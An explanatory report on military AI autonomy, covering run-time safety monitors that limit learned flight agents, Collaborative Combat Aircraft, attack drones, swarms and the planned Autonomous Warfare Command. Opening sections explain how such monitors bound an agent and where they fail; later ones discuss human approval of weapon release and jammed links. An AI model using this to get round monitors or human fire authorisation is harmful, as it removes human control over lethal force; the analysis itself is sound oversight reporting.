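Imagine that an agent must stay above a certain altitude, called the floor. A monitor that waited until the aircraft reached the floor would act too late. It could instead limit the descent:

maximum descent rate = 0.1 per second × height above the floor.

The aircraft may then descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, but only 20 feet per second when it is 200 feet above. If it starts at 1,000 feet and always descends as fast as the rule allows, its height after t seconds is 1,000 × e^(−0.1t). It is 368 feet above the floor after ten seconds and 50 feet after thirty, and it never reaches the floor. If the agent commands a descent of 150 feet per second at 1,000 feet, the rule reduces it to 100, but it leaves a command of 60 unchanged.

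This works perfectly only if the aircraft can change its descent rate at once. To follow the limit at 1,000 feet, it has to slow its descent by 10 feet per second every second. Suppose a heavily loaded drone can manage only half of that and takes one second to respond. (These figures are invented.) If it is descending at 100 feet per second when the monitor acts, it loses 100 feet during the delay and another

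100² / (2 × 5) = 1,000 feet

while it levels off. It ends up 100 feet below the floor, although it was within the limit when the monitor acted.

The monitor therefore needs a stricter rule that accounts for the full stopping distance. This drone is safe only while its height above the floor is at least v + v²/10, where v is its descent rate.

| Height above the floor | Limit under the simple rule | Fastest descent the drone can still stop |
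|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 feet | 200 feet per second | 137 feet per second |
| 1,000 feet | 100 feet per second | 95 feet per second |
| 200 feet | 20 feet per second | 40 feet per second |

Above 900 feet, the simple rule allows descents that this drone cannot stop in time, and below that height it is more cautious than necessary. An F-16 in a 5 g pull-up could level off from a descent of 100 feet per second in about 40 feet, plus the height lost during the delay, so the simple rule would protect it at all three heights. The right limit depends on the aircraft, so a monitor that is safe on a fighter could let a cargo drone descend below the floor. If the agent is pushing the nose down when the monitor acts, the descent will speed up during the delay, and the limit must be even lower.

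### What the monitor cannot check

As long as the monitor's altitude reading and its model of the aircraft are correct, the aircraft stays above the floor whatever the agent does, even if the agent has learned badly or contains a programming error.

But the guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Suppose ice on the wings halves the rate at which the drone can slow its descent. If it were at 1,000 feet and descending at 95 feet per second, which the stricter rule allows, it would need about 1,900 feet to level off. Engineers can add a buffer or have the monitor assume the worst plausible performance. Both rule out some flying that would have been safe, and neither helps if conditions are worse than expected.

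Monitors also can't check whether an agent's tactics are sound. An agent can stay within all 200 limits and still fly into an enemy's line of fire or chase the wrong aircraft. The aircraft can measure its height above a floor, but it has no way to measure whether there is a good reason to break off an attack.

A drone has no pilot to take over after the monitor acts, so the backup has to fly the aircraft until it is safe to return control to the agent. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling in a safe area as one possibility. This would suit a test range, but a drone flying in predictable circles over a battlefield would be an easy target.

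Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the Test Pilot School, said in the 2024 video that there was no civil or military route to certifying learned software for flight-critical tasks. Run-time assurance may offer a way round this. NASA intends to use it that way in its layered software for drones, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard for using the method on unmanned aircraft. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. An agent that set off the monitor every few minutes might never crash, but it would not finish its mission.

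### Dodging missiles and using real sensors

In 2025 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles, in a project called HAVE REMY. The teams used simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, so that the agents could not rely on one exact model of the aircraft. The teams hoped the real jet would behave like some mixture of the simulated ones. At least five agents then controlled the X-62A on about six flights against simulated missiles, Aerospace America reports. The flights covered more than 100 test points, and in at least one case Lockheed Martin's engineers corrected the code and reloaded it within hours, according to The Aviationist (2026).

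To turn left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull, but one agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The manoeuvre may have been a good one, or it may have been a quirk of the agent's training that no pilot would copy. The crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety limits, but the participants did not say how often this happened. They considered the project a success because the agents' behaviour carried over from the simulator to the aircraft, and did not judge it by how many missiles the agents dodged.

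Until April 2026, the X-62A's agents had worked without real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed this among the aircraft's main shortcomings, along with the lack of uncooperative opponents. In the April test, called HAVE HEAT, an infrared sensor tracked a T-38 training jet, and an agent used the data to steer the X-62A into position for an attack. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company does not say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The test therefore shows that an agent can fly on live sensor data, but not how well it would do against an enemy who is hiding.

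A parallel test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tried stricter safety rules to keep an agent within limits set by the user. The X-62A's next upgrade will add a new radar, more computing power and modern data links, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force release carried by EIN Presswire.

### From one test aircraft to a group of F-16s

Because the X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, the Air Force has been converting ordinary F-16s for the same work under a programme called VENOM. By 2024 it had planned six conversions. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A kit connects the agent to the jet's controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. On the first flight, the pilot took off, handed control to the agent and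 took it back to land.

The flights are part of Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), DARPA's successor to ACE, which has cost more than $132 million. Valpiani, by then a general managing AIR, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information, while those on the VENOM jets would have the same sensors and gaps in knowledge as human pilots. His description of the X-62A fits the 2023 dogfights better than the infrared tests of April 2026. Flying with such gaps is a much harder problem than AlphaDogfight, because an agent that loses track of its opponent has to work out where the other jet might be.

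The agents will begin with dogfights, then fight single opponents at longer distances, including beyond visual range. Later they will fly in pairs and finally four against four, a task that Valpiani said takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to master. They will also face electronic warfare and simulated missiles. DARPA has announced the first flight but no scores, and a flight that began and ended under human control is little evidence of how an agent will cope with jamming. The Air Force plans to use the agents in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will have no pilot on board to take over.

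## Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters to carry extra missiles and sensors. A pilot in a nearby fighter, or an operator on the ground, gives a CCA broad orders, and its software works out how to follow them. In 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, and the prototypes fired missiles, took orders from an F-22 pilot and flew in formation. These tests are good evidence that the aircraft, software and weapons work together, but there is much less public evidence about how well CCAs would fight or how many one pilot can supervise.

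### Two jets and a plan for 1,000

General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance, which first flew in August 2025. Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury, which began flight tests that October. The main visible difference between the two aircraft is where they carry their missiles. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) explains that the Vengeance has an internal bay, which reduces drag and makes the aircraft harder to detect on radar, while the Fury carries its missiles outside.

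When the Air Force awarded the production contracts in June 2026, Secretary Troy Meink spoke of buying more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade, according to the U.S. Air Force. By October, the goal was 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and a total fleet of 1,000, ExecutiveGov reports. The Air Force does not appear to have set a date for reaching 1,000. If it has only slightly more than 150 at the end of the decade, it will need almost 350 more within two or three years to meet the 2032 goal.

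### Buying the software separately

A CCA's mission autonomy is the software that chooses its tactics. The Air Force buys it separately from the jet and its flight autonomy, often from a different company.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, links the mission software to the flight software. Standards like this generally fix the form of the messages that programs exchange. For example, mission software might ask for a certain heading, height and speed, and each aircraft's flight software would then turn the same request into movements of its own controls.

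Without a shared standard, the Air Force might have to return to each jet's maker for every improvement in tactics, a problem that the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) calls "vendor lock". In June the Air Force signed six-year agreements with six software suppliers. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, also received production options, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). The three are competing in the first of two six-month phases, and the Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, Airforce Technology reports. Its payments will depend partly on how suitable the software proves in operations and on its personnel's opinion of it.

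Anduril could therefore supply the software for its rival's jet, or the Air Force could choose a competitor's software for Anduril's jet. Once the Air Force picks a main supplier, it may come to depend on that company, but it can still give work to the other five while the agreements last.

The arrangement also requires more testing. A program that follows the standard can exchange messages with both jets but may still fly one of them badly. If its developers tuned it on the Fury, it may miscalculate how quickly the Vengeance can turn or how much fuel it burns. To be 95% confident that a program fails in fewer than 1% of runs on a given aircraft, testers need about 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. Testing three programs on two aircraft would take about 1,800 runs, and a major software update could mean repeating many of them.

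Most of these runs would have to take place in simulators. A safety monitor like the X-62A's would reduce the work, but it is unclear whether the CCAs carry one.

### One order from an F-22

In October 2026 the pilot of a single-seat F-22 fighter commanded one YFQ-44A drone in flight. According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot sent "high-level directives", which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Shield AI later said its Hivemind software had carried out the orders, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

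The Air Force does not appear to have published the orders, but they may have been similar to those in an earlier test. In February an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for CCA. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists waypoint changes, combat air patrols and simulated attacks among the tasks.

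Suppose the order is to patrol a line 20 nautical miles long. The pilot chooses the line and sends the order over a data link. The mission software picks the route there, the height, the speed and the moment to turn back at each end. The flight software moves the controls. At 400 knots each leg takes three minutes, and a half-circle at 3 degrees per second takes another minute, so the drone turns 15 times an hour without further instructions. (The details of this patrol are invented.)

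The drone patrols only when the pilot orders it to. It then chooses its own turns, which the pilot supervises and can override. The pilot also decides when to end the patrol and whether to attack anything the drone finds.

When a drone plans its own search, its software affects which targets it finds and therefore which can be attacked. If the drone patrols back and forth along a line that runs towards the enemy, its forward-facing radar detects little on the way back. If the software turned the drone back early to save fuel, it might miss an approaching aircraft.

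### The tests of 2026

On 12 February the Air Force announced that two suppliers had begun flight tests of their mission software, Collins on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. The announcement seems to have been premature for Shield AI, which wrote a day later that its flights would take place "in the coming months" (Shield AI, 2026). *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reported the company's first test flight on 26 February. Shield AI said the software had handled changes to the mission in flight and shown some initial behaviours.

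General Atomics claimed that Collins' software followed commands from the ground during a flight of more than four hours, according to *Air Force Validates Open-Architecture Autonomy Across CCA Prototypes*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The February work is good evidence that one company's software can fly another company's jet, but weaker evidence that the Air Force can move software from one jet to the other, because each software supplier worked with only one jet.

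On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff, injuring nobody. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president said the fault came from a new autopilot designed for the CCA prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

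An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to calculate how fast it must go to lift off and how sharply it will respond to the controls. Lift grows with the square of speed, so if the weight figure is about 10% too low, the autopilot will try to lift off about 5% too slowly. If the centre of gravity is wrong, it may raise the nose too far or not far enough. The company has not explained in these accounts which way the figures were wrong or what the jet did next.

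The accident was a failure of flight autonomy, and nothing in General Atomics' explanation points to the mission software. Flight autonomy can fail too, although it is supposedly easier than mission autonomy. The company changed the software and resumed flights after safety reviews. The explanation comes from the manufacturer, and the Air Force does not appear to have published its own investigation.

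At about the time of the crash, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs, flew a series of sorties with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Military Times' *Air Force unit executes test of Anduril’s semiautonomous combat drone* describes how they loaded mission plans from a rugged laptop, started the automatic taxi and takeoff, and gave the jet tasks in flight. Anduril said a handful of maintainers had learned to prepare the jet for its next flight after only a couple of days' training.

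In July a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile, an air-to-air AIM-120 without a live warhead. The target was virtual, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). The test could therefore show that the jet released the missile safely and that the links between operator, aircraft and weapon worked, but not that the missile would have hit a real aircraft trying to escape.

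Later that month, the Experimental Operations Unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to practise operating from scattered bases. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that airmen refuelled the jets, loaded dummy missiles and launched them again. The jets also shared the local airspace with crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios. The Air Force's operational testers collected data, but the Air Force does not appear to have published how many flights it planned and completed, or how often something broke.

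According to Shield AI, whose software flew the aircraft, several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range on 26 October, at most about three weeks after the F-22 test. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relays Defense News, reports that the company did not give the number or type of aircraft. The account also includes no score. Keeping formation is a real step beyond controlling one jet, but the description would fit two aircraft following an agreed plan as well as six outmanoeuvring an opponent.

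In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay, again at a digital target. In early December, two jets of each type flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed forces. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*, relaying The War Zone, quotes the unit's director of operations, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who said in September that nobody had yet tried this with CCAs "for real". No results were public when the aircraft arrived. The exercise could be the best test so far, because a pilot in a large force has to deal with other fighters, radio traffic and changes of plan as well as the drones.

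### Who fires, and what happens when the link fails

The Air Force made its clearest promise about weapons in its July statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026). It said that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapon programmes, said the tests showed that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

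Both can be true if the pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and authorises the attack, and the drone then flies to a firing position, prepares the missile and times the shot. The CCA would then be a semi-autonomous weapon system. But the "parameters" could also be an area and a type of aircraft. A drone that chose its own target within those limits would be an autonomous weapon system and would have to go through the Pentagon's stricter approval process. The Air Force's promise seems to exclude this, but a precise definition of the parameters would settle the question better.

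The statement also refers only to "a human operator", who could be the fighter pilot or someone on the ground. It would matter which of them had the authority to fire, especially if they disagreed about what the target was.

The Air Force says the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", but an enemy could make this impossible by jamming the link. In that statement, the Air Force does not explain what a CCA would do then. The aircraft could fly home or circle at a point chosen before takeoff, and the promise of constant command implies that it would not start a new attack.

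It is harder to decide what the drone should do if the link fails after the pilot has authorised an attack. Suppose the drone needs 40 seconds to reach its firing position and loses the link after ten. In the remaining 30 seconds, the pilot may learn that the target is a friendly aircraft but be unable to call off the attack. If the drone fires anyway, as a Switchblade could continue towards its selected target, it may kill an ally, but if it always breaks off, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. The Air Force does not appear to have said publicly which a CCA would do.

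### How many drones one pilot can supervise

The Air Force has planned to pair 1,000 CCAs with 500 advanced fighters, according to New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*. That averages two per fighter, but a purchasing ratio does not show that one pilot can manage two in combat. In the October test, the F-22 pilot had only one.

Imagine that each decision about a drone takes the pilot ten seconds. On a quiet patrol each drone needs a decision every two minutes, and in a fight it needs one every 20 seconds. (These numbers are invented.)

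| Situation | One drone | Two drones | Four drones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quiet patrol | 8% of the pilot's time | 17% | 33% |
| Fight | 50% | 100% | 200% |

A pilot who can comfortably supervise four drones on patrol could be overwhelmed by two in a fight, when the pilot's own aircraft also needs the most attention. A test on a quiet range could therefore overestimate how many drones a pilot can supervise in combat.

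General Atomics has tried to make each decision quicker. In a company-funded flight in October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 with a tablet. A company vice-president has admitted that it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a fighter and using its weapons, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force*. For the February 2026 flight, the team replaced the tablet with government software running on the F-22 and a new pilot interface. This seems like an improvement, though SlashGear gives no measurements of how much effort it saved.

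Giving one order to a whole group of drones is another way to reduce the pilot's work. Shield AI's June contract covers software for several aircraft working together under human supervision, which Shield AI (2026) says will lighten the operator's load. This would help more with patrols and formation flying than with weapons, because the pilot still has to judge each target. If the pilot approved four attacks with one button, each target would get less thought, just as faster target lists leave reviewers less time for each building.

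The Air Force could also have people on the ground supervise some of the drones. It says it tested portable command posts for CCAs in Ohio in August. A ground operator doesn't have to fly a fighter at the same time, but may be much farther from the drones and depend on a longer communications link.

No public workload data seem to exist for any of these methods. A useful experiment would have the same pilots fly the same battle with no drones, then one, two and four. Researchers would jam the link in some runs and count late decisions, missed radio calls and wrongly approved shots in all of them.

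### Doubts about cost and readiness

The case for CCAs depends heavily on price. New Atlas cites an estimate that one would cost about a third as much as a conventional fighter to build and operate. At that price, the Air Force could lose drones three times as often as fighters for the same cost in aircraft, and would lose no pilots. If a drone cost two-thirds as much as a fighter, the Air Force could lose drones only one and a half times as often.

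For the 2027 fiscal year, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs and $1.37 billion for research and development. Stassis gives a total of $2.37 billion, which appears to leave out another $150 million for advance purchases. The House passed a defence bill that would cut the research money by nearly $137 million, about a tenth, MeriTalk reports. General Atomics is paying for part of its production itself until the government's funding plans are clearer, according to Indian Defense News. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, has defended the programme by arguing that the Air Force needs "affordable mass", meaning large numbers of aircraft it can accept losing.

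The Air Force also placed its production orders early. In June neither jet had fired a missile, been directed from an F-22 or joined a large exercise, and one had crashed ten weeks earlier. The Air Force says it learns faster by giving prototypes to the people who will use them. In an April release quoted by Military Times, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs its fighter purchases, said that this lets the service "trade operational risk with acquisition risk in real-time". Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, who commands the operational testers, said that exercises like the one at Creech can provide data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk.

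This is a reasonable way to develop the mission software, which the Air Force can replace on jets it already has. If Emerald Flag shows that a program wastes fuel or confuses pilots, the suppliers can correct it before the choice in summer 2027. The approach is riskier for the airframes, because the Air Force may have paid for the first batch before Emerald Flag reveals any need for a longer range or a bigger weapons bay.

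## Attack drones, swarms and the planned drone command

The US armed forces also want drones cheap enough to lose by the hundred. LUCAS, a drone that costs about $35,000 and explodes on its target, was first used in combat in February 2026, in the campaign against Iran. Jamming gives designers a strong reason to make such drones more autonomous, because a drone that loses its radio link must either complete its mission without an operator or abort. The Pentagon's first attempt to field thousands of cheap drones seems to have delivered only hundreds by its deadline of August 2025. The Pentagon now plans to bring its scattered drone work under one command by October 2027.

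### What jamming does to a drone

A remotely flown drone usually depends on two sets of radio signals. One carries the operator's commands and the drone's video, and the other comes from navigation satellites. A jammer drowns them out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The defender has an advantage when the jammer is closer to the drone than the operator is, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Satellite signals are even easier to drown out because they travel about 20,000 kilometres.

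Without satellites, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements. Its sensors measure acceleration and turns, and software adds these up from the last known position. Small errors grow quickly. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the force of gravity, the error in position after t seconds is

½ × 0.01 × t².

That is 18 metres after one minute but 1,800 metres after ten.

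Visual navigation corrects this drift with a camera. Software matches features on the ground, such as a road junction or a bend in a river, to a stored satellite image and calculates where the drone must be to see them from that angle. Regular matches keep the error small. The method works badly over the sea or fresh snow, where there is little to match, and cloud can hide the ground. A month of bombing may also make a town look different from its stored image.

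If the target is a vehicle, the drone also has to find it on arrival. In one form of final homing, the operator marks the vehicle in the video while the link to the drone still works. The software then looks for the same object in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. This helps even without jamming, because a hill can block the link as the drone descends.

The operator has selected the target, so the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, like the Switchblade in its final dive. But suppose smoke hides the launcher for five seconds, and two similar vehicles are there when the smoke clears. If the software picks the vehicle that more closely resembles the launcher, it has arguably chosen a target, though its designers might call this tracking. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy can defeat the drone with smoke.

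The link may also fail before anyone has marked a target. The drone can then fly home, strike coordinates that someone chose before launch, or search for a target by itself. Only a drone that searches by itself can hit a launcher that has moved, and such a drone is an autonomous weapon.

### LUCAS in tests and in combat

The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) comes from the Arizona company SpektreWorks. Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) describes it as a spin-off of the company's FLM 136, a target drone that imitates Iran's Shahed-136 so that US forces can practise against it. The FLM 136 has a range of around 500 miles and carries up to 40 pounds, but LUCAS may differ.

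The Pentagon introduced LUCAS quickly. On 3 December 2025 Centcom announced that it had a squadron of the drones in the Middle East. According to Airforce Technology's *US CENTCOM confirms first combat use of LUCAS drones*, they were evaluated at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground that same month, so some of the testing may have overlapped with the deployment. On 16 December the crew of a warship in the Gulf launched one from the flight deck. The admiral in charge, quoted in NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*, called it the first successful launch from a naval vessel. The launch did not show whether a LUCAS can find a target through jamming.

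Ten weeks later, on 28 February, US forces fired LUCAS drones at Iran. Centcom used one-way attack drones again in July, at sea as well as in the air, according to Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026), which carries a CNN report. Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026) reports that in August Centcom announced a multinational task force for attack drones that operate above, on and below the sea. The announcements of the first strikes, as quoted in the press, did not give the number of drones or the share that hit their targets. They are evidence that US forces can launch such drones in war, but little evidence of how well the drones work.

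Even less is public about what a LUCAS decides in flight. Centcom's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) says that the drones are "designed to operate autonomously" but does not explain the phrase. It could describe a drone that searches for targets, or one with only flight autonomy, which flies a programmed route to fixed coordinates. In *Iran strike marks first time US used new one-way attack drones* (Slayton, 2026), Samuel Bendett, who studies military drones at a Washington think tank, said it was unclear how US forces had used LUCAS. He noted that it can loiter and strike "at appropriate time", which means a person or a program has to choose when it strikes.

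The opening attacks targeted command centres, air defences, launch sites and airfields, many of them fixed. It seems most likely that people entered the coordinates of the fixed targets before launch. If so, LUCAS was used as a semi-autonomous weapon in that campaign, even if its software can do more.

The LUCAS drone's main advantage is its low price. If a cruise missile costs $2 million, the same money buys 57 drones. If defenders shoot down nine in ten, they use more than 50 interceptors, and five or six drones still get through. (The missile's price and the loss rate are hypothetical.) But each drone carries only 40 pounds of payload, so six carry 240 pounds, which may destroy a radar but would do little to a bunker.

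### One operator and many drones

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) paper *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) defines swarming as cooperative behaviour in which uncrewed systems coordinate with one another to accomplish a mission. By this definition, 57 drones launched at once are not a swarm if each follows a separate programmed route. CRS expects swarming to require further advances in AI, networks or both.

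A swarm's operator sets a task, such as finding missile launchers in a valley, with a boundary, a time limit and rules on weapons, but does not steer the drones. Software then divides the work among them. One common method resembles an auction, in which each drone calculates how much time or fuel a job would take and the drones compare results by radio.

Suppose two drones must search a wood and a road. Drone A is four minutes from the wood and five from the road, while drone B is five minutes from the wood and ten from the road. If the nearest drone takes the first job, A goes to the wood and B needs ten minutes to reach the road. If the software compares complete plans, it sends A to the road and B to the wood, and both arrive in five minutes. When the enemy shoots down one drone, the others can divide its work in the same way. The drones need radio links with each other to do this. If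 a jammer cuts those links, both drones may search the wood and neither the road, so the designers need a fallback, such as search areas that people assign before launch.

This arrangement greatly reduces the number of operators. Flying 1,000 drones at once takes 1,000 people if each controls one, but 50 if each controls 20. The number of attacks a person can judge doesn't rise in the same way. Imagine that 20 drones each find a vehicle that their software labels a launcher, and that the label is right 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) An operator who spends 30 seconds on each needs ten minutes, and some of the launchers may have driven off by then. An operator who approved the whole task in advance needs no more time, but on average two of the 20 attacks will hit something else. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is

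1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

In practice the errors may not be independent, because all 20 drones run the same software.

Approving a task is still a real decision. The operator can consider whether civilians are likely to be in the valley, exclude the village from the attack area or forbid attacks after dark. But the operator can't reject a specific target, such as a milk tanker, before a drone has found it. The approval also goes out of date, because a task that looked safe at noon may lead to an attack at 12:40, when a bus has stopped beside the launcher.

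*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) cites experts who say that faster computing and communication between machines will inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially with swarms. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a commander could let a swarm search by itself and still require a person to approve each attack. That works as long as one drone can send a picture back and receive an answer, so jamming makes the rule hardest to follow where commanders most want to use swarms.

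### Replicator

The Pentagon's first large attempt to buy such drones was Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced it in August 2023 and promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, across several domains such as air and sea. The aim was to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The systems had to be cheap enough to lose, and ideally cheaper than the interceptors an enemy would fire at them. The Pentagon confirmed only a few of the systems it chose, including the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, and picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control.

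Replicator had apparently fielded hundreds of drones by the deadline, but the evidence for this number is weaker than the many reports of it suggest. In DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025), T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said that his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones" by the time he left and that thousands more were on contract. The Congressional Research Service attributes the same number to one former defence official, who may well be Allen. He left in June 2025, two months before the deadline, when more drones were still coming off the production line. The Washington Times (2025) also found that the program seemed to have fielded only hundreds, but the exact number is classified. A shortfall is therefore likely, but its size is unknown.

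Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, published their own history of the program, *Move Fast and Scale*, in June 2026. They write that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025, that they cannot say whether it met the deadline, and that it may have reached its goal since. They have an obvious interest in the program's reputation, but theirs is the most detailed public account.

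Late funding was probably one cause of the shortfall. Hicks had planned to spend about $1 billion over two years without asking Congress for a special fund. The 2024 defence budget arrived six months late, a delay equal to a quarter of the program's lifetime. Congress passed no regular defence budget for 2025, and a stopgap law largely froze spending at its existing level. American industry was also weak in this field, because the Chinese company DJI dominated the market for small drones and many of their parts.

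An opinion article in Defense One (2026) puts more of the blame on the drones, which it says had persistent technical problems, did not connect well with existing command systems, and were too expensive and slow to build in large numbers. The price complaint is plausible. If $1 billion had bought 3,000 systems, they would have averaged about $333,000 each, nearly ten times as much as a LUCAS, though the 3,000 is an assumption and the money also paid for software. These explanations are compatible, since a factory that gets its orders six months late will deliver late even if the design is sound.

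The Pentagon's next plan relies on much cheaper aircraft. In December 2025 it launched Drone Dominance, a program meant to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years with $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That is about $2,900 per drone. The Army expected tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Most deliveries would therefore come in the second year, and outsiders might again learn of a shortfall only near the deadline.

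### From a portfolio manager to a command

By 2026 several offices were buying drones or defences against them, often with separate budgets. In 2025 Replicator moved from the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies, to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a single post to oversee this work, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*, the manager's powers cover small and medium-sized drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and software for autonomy and swarming. The list does not include large aircraft such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The manager can also impose common technical standards, which should make it easier for drones from different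 companies to work in one swarm.

Three months later, in a speech at Quantico, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The portfolio manager's office leads the preparations, called Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, is its chief executive. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the project will try out "warfighting acquisition", bringing operators and entrepreneurs together and moving decisions and money closer to frontline units.

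Other parts of the plan followed in October. A new task force within Special Operations Command is absorbing the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, which cites Breaking Defense. Each service will also set up its own component of the new command, Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

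Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on deadlines set by a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December and choose a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can do some of its work, by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. The wording does not specify whether the command would send drones into battle itself or supply them to others, such as Centcom.

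### What needs an act of Congress

Accounts disagree on whether the president can create the command alone. Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command requires authorisation by law. The National Law Review argues that the president can establish one under an existing statute, 10 USC 161, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, and has to notify Congress within 60 days. This account is more convincing because it cites both a statute and a precedent. The Senate would still have to confirm the four-star commander, but Congress would not have to pass a new law.

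Combatant commands normally direct forces in a region or for a particular task, while the services recruit, train and equip those forces. Special Operations Command is an exception, with its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Hegseth wants similar powers for the new command, and these may need legislation. The November memo says that if Congress passes nothing, he "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could then open on time with weaker powers, which a later defence secretary could take back.

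The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own version in its defence bill for 2027, which would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget line, dedicated career fields and authority to run operational tests, but less power to buy equipment than Hegseth wants. As of October, only the Senate's bill included the provision.

### For and against one command

Supporters of a separate command can point to the services' record with drones. Robert Gates, defence secretary during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that remotely flown aircraft were part of their future. The Navy spent years on a carrier drone meant to scout and strike, but ended up with one that refuels other aircraft. A command with its own budget and career paths would not have to win over officers who had built their careers on crewed aircraft. It could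 also move faster. Hegseth says the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system built to adapt. A drone that works in spring may be useless by autumn if the enemy changes its jammers.

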